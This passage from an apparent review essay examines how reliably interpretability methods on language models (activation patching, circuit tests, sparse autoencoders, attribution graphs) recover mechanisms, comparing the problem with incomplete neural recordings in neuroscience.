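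Another way to rank units is by betweenness, the number of shortest paths that pass through each one. *Reliability of rank order in sampled networks* found that this ranking is particularly unreliable when the network has separate communities. A unit that appears to be the only bridge between two communities may rank much lower once the researcher records a second bridge.

Researchers have tested these effects on brain recordings by discarding some of the data. *The sensitivity of network statistics to incomplete electrode sampling on intracranial EEG* used recordings from electrodes implanted in 28 people with epilepsy. The researchers removed subsets of the electrode contacts and recalculated several network measures, some of which were much more sensitive to the removal than others. They also propose repeatedly removing random contacts to estimate how confident one can be in each patient's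 results.

### Hiding units on purpose

A literature search turned up no study that hides some of a language model's units and measures how its functional-connectivity map changes.

The closest experiment I found used networks much smaller than language models. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded random subsets of the neurons in one layer and trained a second network to predict the first network's outputs from these recordings. Recording about 20% of the neurons at a time gave predictions almost as accurate as recording the whole layer. When they recorded fewer neurons at a time, more data improved the predictions only up to a limit. Recording many different subsets in turn largely made up for the subsets' small size.

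This experiment measured how well the recorded neurons predicted the output, not whether a map of their connections was correct. Its result is therefore more like the success of probes on random parts of an image classifier than like the errors in inferred connections.

Pruning studies also compare a network before and after it loses some of its parts, but a pruned unit no longer affects the network, whereas an unrecorded unit still drives the units that the researcher records. For example, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, removed up to 70% of an image classifier's parameters, using the correlations in its output layer to decide which units to keep. They recovered its original accuracy by retraining only that layer.

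Pruning can also test whether functional networks survive damage to the model. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) removed half the parameters from two language models and compared their ICA networks before and after. The best-matching networks had correlations between 0.50 and 0.97, depending on the model and the pruning method. Two models of the same design, trained separately by other developers, had best matches of only 0.21 and 0.30 with one of the originals. The scores help trace a model's origin, but each is the highest among 4,096 pairs of networks, so a high score shows that at least one network survived, while the rest of the map may have changed.

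Hiding units from the analysis would take less computation than pruning them. Li and colleagues' complete analysis of Llama-3.1-8B took about 15 minutes on one processor, so a researcher could repeatedly hide a random half of the heads, redraw the communities and see how often the remaining heads stayed together. Adding the MLP layers to the map would be a more demanding test, since it would show how much the map changes when a whole type of unit is missing.

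## Does knowing every weight remove the problem?

Most functional-connectivity maps of language models infer links from activity, even though anyone with access to a model can read its weights. This access has two advantages over a partial recording of a brain. Researchers don't have to estimate the weights, and they intervene in the complete model, where the units they ignore still respond as usual.

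McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, sum up the first advantage as "the compute graph is the causal graph". A model's code and weights specify which units feed into which, and therefore every route by which one unit can affect another. Common input need not mislead researchers either, because they can run the same prompt twice and change one unit the second time. Any difference in the output must then come from that change.

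Knowing every weight removes the problem for individual connections, because they don't have to be inferred. This is the strongest reason to think that the neuroscientists' problem does not carry over to interpretability. But the weights alone don't show which units produce a particular behaviour, and testing a few units one at a time can give the wrong answer.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose the three-neuron circuit from the discussion of hidden paths is part of an artificial network. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5 and neuron 3 with a weight of 0.8. Neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with a weight of −0.9. A researcher increases neuron 1's activity by 1 and lets everything else respond. Neuron 3 rises by 0.8, so the total effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.22.

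The researcher then repeats the experiment but holds neuron 3 at its original value. Neuron 2 now rises by 0.5, which is the direct effect. Subtracting this from the total effect gives −0.72, the indirect effect through neuron 3.

An experimenter who could not record neuron 3 might have mistaken −0.22 for the weight of a synapse. Here, the total and direct effects are both known exactly. The total effect predicts how neuron 2 changes when neuron 1 changes in the intact network, while the direct effect describes the connection between them.

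The choice between direct and total effects matters when researchers draw a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced links between the MLP neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Ranking them by direct effect gave better circuits than ranking them by total effect. One likely reason is that total effects count some influences twice. If A affects C only through B, a map of total effects has a link from A to C as well as the links from A to B and from B to C.

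### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

In a linear network, each unit has the same effect on every prompt, and doubling the change doubles the effect. Language models are nonlinear. To see how that matters, suppose neuron 3 stays silent until its input exceeds 0.4, and then responds only to the excess. If neuron 1 starts at zero, the effects on neuron 2 are as follows:

| Increase in neuron 1 | Direct effect | Effect through neuron 3 | Total effect |
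|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.08 | −0.08 |

With the same weights, neuron 1's effect on neuron 2 depends on the size of the increase and on the prompt. A small increase in neuron 1 excites neuron 2, but a large one inhibits it. On a prompt where other units already give neuron 3 an input of 0.4, any increase in neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2, by 0.22 for each increase of 1.

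Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this dependence affects activation patching, one of the standard ways to test a unit. Patching uses two prompts, an original and an altered one. A researcher can insert a unit's altered activation into the original run and see how much the output suffers. Or she can insert its original activation into the altered run and see how much the output recovers. Let $Y_{rm}$ be the model's output, where $r$ is the state of the rest of the model, $m$ is the state of the unit, and 1 and 0 stand for original and altered. The two measurements are

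$$Y_{11} - Y_{10} \quad\text{and}\quad Y_{01} - Y_{00},$$

and the difference between them is the interaction between the unit and the rest of the model:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the output responds linearly to what the unit and the rest of the model contribute. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much the unit and the rest of the model each change and how curved the response is. Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions.

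They checked this on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both measurements ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The measurements agreed much less on the indirect-object task, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the altered prompt contained three unrelated names, the rank correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

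One example of the disagreement is a head from the Name Movers, a group that copies the correct name to the output. Researchers score this task by the logit difference, or how much higher the model scores the correct name than the other one. Restoring this head in the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the original run lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Neither number is wrong, but a researcher who used only the second could easily underestimate the head's importance.

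Tests on networks with known circuits may understate the problem. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 of these transformers and found them negligible throughout 99 of them.

A further difficulty is that different mechanisms can give the same results in every test of a single unit. Return to the linear version of neuron 3, with all three neurons starting at zero, and suppose that neuron 2's response has an extra term:

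$$x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 - 0.9\,x_3 + \lambda\,x_1(x_3 - 0.8\,x_1).$$

The extra term is zero if the researcher changes neuron 1 alone, because neuron 3 then follows at $0.8\,x_1$, and also if she changes neuron 3 alone, because $x_1$ is then zero. Neither test can detect $\lambda$, however many times she repeats it. To detect it, she would have to raise neuron 1 while holding neuron 3 at zero, which gives $0.5 - 0.8\lambda$ for an increase of 1.

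Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much tests of one unit at a time can miss. They considered a case where the units affect one another linearly, but the output can be any cubic polynomial in their activities. With two units, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and the tests can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five units, it has 56 coefficients, and the tests can determine only 16 independent combinations, which leaves 40 (71%) undetermined.

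Trained models were less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-unit tests always gave some information about every possible cubic interaction, but it was often weak. In 171 of those runs, the interaction the researchers predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when they changed both sites together.

An interaction that is hard to detect may also be too small to matter. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection in the indirect-object circuit, which runs to a Name Mover from a head that steers attention away from the repeated name. They measured the effect of the Name Mover's output before and after changing the other head. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a second test on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They call this result exploratory, but for this connection, at least, the simple measurement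 seems to hold well when the other head changes.

### Units that can replace each other

Redundancy creates a larger problem. Suppose that units $u$ and $v$ both have an activity of 1 and that the output is

$$y = \min(1,\,u + v).$$

The output is 1 when both units are present and stays 1 if a researcher removes either one. It falls to 0 only if she removes both. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Someone who studied only $u$ and found that it could produce the output without $v$ might conclude that $v$ is not involved. Testing more prompts would not correct either conclusion, and the weights cannot be known more precisely because they are already exact.

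Removing both units reveals the redundancy, but a researcher has to know which units to remove together. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Shilov and colleagues identified six neurons as controlling the word after "an", though removing any one of them had almost no effect. The layers containing those neurons have roughly 6 × 10²⁶ possible groups of six, far too many to find the right one by trying them all.

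Brains contain similar arrangements. *Methods matter*, a review of methods for disabling parts of the brain, describes two structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Animals that permanently lose one have only temporary difficulty, but those that lose both have lasting difficulty. Hu and colleagues cite a case where the two sides of the mouse brain support each other. When experimenters briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side, the area's activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not return to that pattern before the movement was due.

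*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested how well removing pairs of units reveals redundancy in a synthetic network with a known structure. The method recovered the redundant pairs. Increasing the number of pairs tested from 4 to 56 cut the error in predicting the effects of untested removals from 0.0335 to 0.0148. But the tests did not reliably identify synergy, where units contribute more together than the sum of their separate effects.

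### Compensation after damage

In the example of $u$ and $v$, both units are active from the start, but some units take over only after others are damaged. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the correct name. They selected eight of these heads and called them Backup Name Movers.

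They suggested that dropout might be responsible, because switching off random units during training could teach a network to work without any particular one. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the tests to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct next token's score with the change in that score when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

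Compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation's result by a standard factor.

Some of the compensation doesn't require any other head or neuron to change. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else in it slightly larger. If $S'$ is the new value, this alone changes the score by

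$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\times\text{original score} + \frac{S}{S'}\times\text{change in direct contribution}.$$

If the original score is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. So a 2% change in scale can hide more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured.

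*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for the missing Name Movers to two heads that usually lower the correct name's score. These heads lower it less once the Name Movers are gone.

The Backup Name Movers also differ from one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 after the Name Movers were removed. Another lowered the logit difference by 0.36 before the removal and raised it by 0.24 afterward. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers contributed about the same amount before and after, so they were not really acting as backups. A head's individual score in the intact model would not have shown which pattern it followed.

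Experiments on songbirds show how damage can mislead in the other direction. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed a small area of the zebra finch brain called Nif, and the birds resumed singing two days later with nearly normal songs. When they instead silenced Nif with a drug in other adult birds, those birds produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds just starting to learn. The drug result alone would suggest that the song depends on Nif.

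The explanation lay in HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and is essential for song. In four birds, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. This disrupted HVC's activity, but the activity recovered over the next few days, as did the song. HVC could generate the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input. The temporary silencing had therefore made Nif look more important for song than it was. Similarly, temporarily silencing motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned sequence of lever presses that survived permanent damage to the same area.

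A similar error can occur in a language model if setting a unit to zero removes a steady input that later units depend on. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over related prompts, which removes the information about particular names but keeps the steady part. HVC took days to adjust, but a model's weights do not change during a run, so its other units compensate immediately and return to normal as soon as the researcher restores the missing unit.

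If a behaviour survives an ablation, the removed unit may not have been involved, or other units may have taken over its role. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes the same ambiguity when animals recover from brain lesions. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found it in models that reason through internal vectors, or "latent thoughts", instead of written steps. Removing the thoughts from one model lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task about paths through a graph. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%.

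Aswal and colleagues tested whether the graph-task thoughts mattered when present by inserting them into a run on a different prompt. This did not restore the original output at all, whereas inserting the activations from the original prompt's tokens largely did. The thoughts had apparently contributed little. An experimenter cannot run this test on a lesioned animal, because it would require copying activity from one moment into another.

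### Testing a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit have to show that it is sufficient for the behaviour and that it leaves nothing out. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task. To test sufficiency, which they call faithfulness, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. The logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10 with only the circuit, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

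Sufficiency is not enough if the model contains redundant units. In the example of $u$ and $v$, a circuit containing only $u$ reproduces the output perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. A complete circuit behaves like the model not only when both are intact but also after a researcher removes the same set of units, $K$, from each. The quantity

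$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should therefore be small for every $K$ in the circuit. If $C$ and $K$ both consist of $u$ alone, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model's remains 1, and the omission of $v$ becomes obvious.

The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role gave small differences. But when they searched for the worst cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. The circuit evidently did not include all the ways the model could do the task.

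A circuit can closely match a model's score and still be incomplete. One smaller circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct name, among others. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but even removing heads at random showed that parts were missing.

The explanation also covers only one type of unit. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. They could remove any single MLP layer after the first without much harm, but the model failed when they removed all of these layers together. The MLP layers are therefore necessary for the task, though testing each one separately would suggest that most are not.

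Heads outside a circuit can have opposite effects depending on whether the circuit is present. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests, removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed.

Circuits of individual neurons can be small. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts built from four simple sentence patterns. For example, "The parents" should continue with "are", not "is". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the two verb forms. About 100 neurons were enough to control that choice. With about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, the circuit scored almost perfectly on both faithfulness and completeness.

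Earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output as the units of their circuits, but these are arbitrary in the same way as the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues' test of completeness is less demanding than Wang and colleagues'. They score it as

$$\frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

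where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score when every candidate unit has its average activity. The result is 0 if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidates. This corresponds to Wang and colleagues' test with a single choice of $K$, the whole circuit.

It can miss a unit that replaces only part of a circuit. Suppose three units all have an activity of 1 and the output is

$$y = v \times \max(u, w).$$

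A circuit of $u$ and $v$ outputs 1 by itself, and removing it reduces the full network's output to 0, so it passes both tests. But removing only $u$ leaves the full network's output at 1, because $w$ replaces it, and reduces the circuit's output to 0. The near-perfect scores for the 200 neurons are good evidence that the remaining MLP neurons could not do the task without them, but some of those remaining neurons might still be able to replace a few of the 200. The scores do not show which attention heads the circuit depends on, because the candidates were all MLP neurons.

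Small neuron-level circuits can still help predict how to change a model. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found a neuron associated with state capitals. In most of 50 such questions, changing its activity could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They also sorted 23 neurons from the Dallas example into six groups and rescaled one group at a time. Rescaling changed the top prediction for five of the groups, but not for the sixth, which was associated with the general idea of a state. That group may be redundant or unimportant, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

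### What causal claims assume

An intervention shows that changing a unit changed the output. A researcher needs further assumptions to conclude that the unit is part of the model's usual mechanism, for example that no other unit can do the same job and that the intervention did not activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions and argue that any paper making causal claims should state them and test at least one.

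An audit of 30 interpretability papers found none with a section on identification assumptions. However, the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year and venue. Abstracts rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section, so this result is weak evidence about the papers themselves. A smaller audit of ten papers, which included searches of the main text, also found no dedicated section, although six of the papers discussed some of their assumptions. One person did the coding for this smaller audit. The papers were chosen deliberately, so neither audit can show how common the omission is in the field.

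Lin and Liu also counted papers that treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as enough to support a causal claim. They found 19 among the 30 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. The coders often disagreed about what counted, and some of the judgements seem harsh. For example, the smaller audit records no test that could have counted against Wang and colleagues' circuit, although their completeness test did count against it and they reported the failures.

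Interpretability researchers can reply that their interventions already provide stronger evidence than most experiments on brains. They can change one attention head and nothing else, repeat the prompt exactly and record how every other unit responds. Experimenters who silence brain tissue have to compromise. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex, notes that a treatment strong enough to silence a whole area may spread to its neighbours, while a weaker one may spare enough tissue to preserve the behaviour. Otchy and colleagues tried to destroy Nif in the 11 birds whose HVC they recorded from, and succeeded in only 4.

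This reply is convincing about the quality of each test, but it does not help with untested combinations of units. Ablating a single Name Mover is just as precise as ablating all three. The advantage is greatest for heads and neurons, because researchers can at least list the ones they have not tested, but they cannot list features that their tools have failed to extract.

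## What can stand in for true wiring when the units are learned features?

Researchers use a tool to learn features from a model's activations, so they can record every neuron and still miss some of the features they want to study. They also have no wiring map of features to check their results against.

### From neurons to features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

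Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, each as a direction: French text as (1, 0), dogs as (0, 1) and chemistry as (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to chemistry, so neither stands for a single concept.

To recover such directions, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts the activations $x$ into a score for each feature and sets most of the scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

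$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rule that sets scores to zero, $f$ contains the scores that remain, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, and the $b$ terms are constants. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

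One common rule, TopK, keeps only the $k$ highest positive scores. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public dictionaries that keep 16 of 32,768 features for each token.

In the two-neuron example, suppose $k$ = 1, the activations are (3, 4) and the encoder's weights match the three directions. The scores are 3 for French, 4 for dogs and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for chemistry. The encoder keeps only chemistry, and the decoder outputs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activations exactly.

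### Linking features into a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To study those links, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses features to predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

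Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term to each predicted MLP output. This term is the real output minus the predicted one. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much each head reads from each token. The corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

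With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows each contribution as a link. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. These links come from weights and not from correlations, so common input does not create false links as it does in a functional-connectivity map.

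Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that send links but receive none, so a researcher who traces a behaviour back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

### Features the tool never found

Suppose the dictionary in the two-neuron example had no chemistry feature. With $k$ = 1, the encoder would keep the dogs feature, with a score of 4. The reconstruction would be (0, 4), leaving an error of (3, 0), which has 36% of the squared length of the activations. With $k$ = 2, the encoder would keep both French and dogs, and the error would be zero even though the text was about chemistry.

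A missing feature can thus show up as unexplained activity or as misleading activity in the features the tool did find. The second case is more like a partial brain recording, where a hidden neuron's influence can distort the estimated connections between recorded neurons.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for missing features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in a dictionary of 768. An earlier post on the same work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reported that about a third of the features were new.

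One of the unmatched features responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. Elsewhere, the errors were 2.70 and 2.23.

Adding all 657 unmatched features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Adding features that already had a match tended to increase the error, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. This suggests that most of the unmatched features were missing from the smaller dictionary. Random differences between training runs explain little of the gap, since 94% of features matched when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. The exact share of features that match depends on the 0.7 threshold, which they chose after seeing where added features began to increase the error.

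Making the dictionary larger helps less and less. Doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 features lowered the error only from 1.21 to 1.14. Larger dictionaries can also divide up the same information differently. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it rewards fewer active features, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

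To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into components including ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so they describe the features incompletely.

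### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features rather than errors. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

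In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of this difference. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, about 64% of the influence along a two-step path avoids error nodes, but only 41% along a four-step path. Cross-layer features shorten the paths because one feature can replace a chain of similar ones.

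A simpler measure is the share of variance in the MLP outputs that the features fail to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the latest figures, for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base. The table compares it with earlier results from Ameisen and colleagues.

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Average active per token | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
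| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The models and the transcoders' sizes differ too much for these figures to show whether methods are improving. Zhuo and colleagues compared methods on the same model, and theirs left less unexplained than the usual one, which left 32.2%. The middle layers are the hardest to explain. When every layer had the same number of active features, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 was unexplained, and letting the number vary between layers lowered this by less than two percentage points. Li found that sparse autoencoders on three much smaller models left between 6% and 22% unexplained.

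Averages can hide prompts on which the method fails almost completely. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled capital letters to request malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

A graph can also omit part of the mechanism without lowering either score. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not explain why a head attends to one token and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right answer. The graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher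 may need to know why those features are inactive.

The scores also depend on the prompt and the choice of units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose as conversations got longer, for unclear reasons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph of all the MLP neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1 because neurons leave no reconstruction error, so a high score is useful only if people can also understand the units.

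Neurons may still be a reasonable choice. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The paper's subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues found small neuron-level circuits in Llama, which is another reason to keep considering neurons.

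### Why bias is hard to define

To measure an estimate's bias, we need a true value to compare it with. A synapse has a strength whether or not anyone has measured it, but there is no agreed feature graph for a language model. Leask and colleagues found that 43% of features were missing, but they were comparing against a larger dictionary, not a complete list.

We also can't calculate what fraction of the features a tool has found, because the total depends on how we count them. The model with three colours and three shapes could have six features (one for each colour and each shape) or nine (one for each combination). Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They doubt that larger dictionaries will produce such a set, and are uncertain whether one exists.

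Researchers can define narrower errors with a true value to compare against, such as the difference between a reconstruction and the real activations, or between a predicted effect and the measured effect of an intervention. But even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the features interact as the model's own parts do.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop-like pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model works this way, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

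### Many explanations for one network

The lack of an agreed answer would matter less if only one explanation could pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR from simpler operations, such as

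$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

or

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A).$$

The researchers first found 85 circuits that could calculate XOR with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent descriptions on average, for a total of 45,543.

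They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

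A language model is very different from these networks, and stricter tests could eliminate many of the explanations. The 85 circuits only had to work in isolation. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small would probably reject some of them, because it also checks what happens when part of the circuit is missing. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

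Another weakness of the method that starts with an algorithm is that its results depend on how researchers choose to translate a network's activity into the algorithm's steps. They usually allow only linear translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough translation can then recover the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself.

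Sutter and colleagues found that language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task, matched an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy. Requiring a linear translation between model and algorithm avoids this result, but it assumes that the model represents the relevant information linearly, which may be false.

The complexity of the translation may still be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough. A match is therefore better evidence if an equally simple translation fails on the same model with random weights, much as a probe's success means more if the probe fails on random labels.

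### Networks with a known answer

One substitute for a wiring map is a network that researchers built themselves, so they know its circuit. They can write a program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and count how many of the program's links a tool finds, how many it misses, and how many false links it reports. No test on an ordinary language model can score a tool this directly.

A tool that fails on a compiled network is probably unreliable, but success may not carry over to trained models, because compiled networks can be unusually simple. In most of the compiled transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, for example, interactions between units were negligible, unlike in GPT-2.

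Training a network on a simple task does not provide a known circuit, as the many explanations for XOR show. Researchers can also train chosen neurons to act as the steps of a chosen algorithm, so that copying their activity between runs has the intended effect. This gives them one explanation they know is valid, but others may also fit, and it would be unfair to mark a tool wrong for finding one of those.

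Some assumptions guarantee a unique answer. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) proves that when many small units influence one another through a few underlying factors, those factors can be recovered, apart from trivial relabelling, if each has "anchor" units. Some anchors must influence only that factor, and others must be influenced only by it. The paper tests the theory in simulations with known factors. Nobody knows whether large language models meet these conditions, and superposition is a reason for doubt because it means many neurons take part in several concepts.

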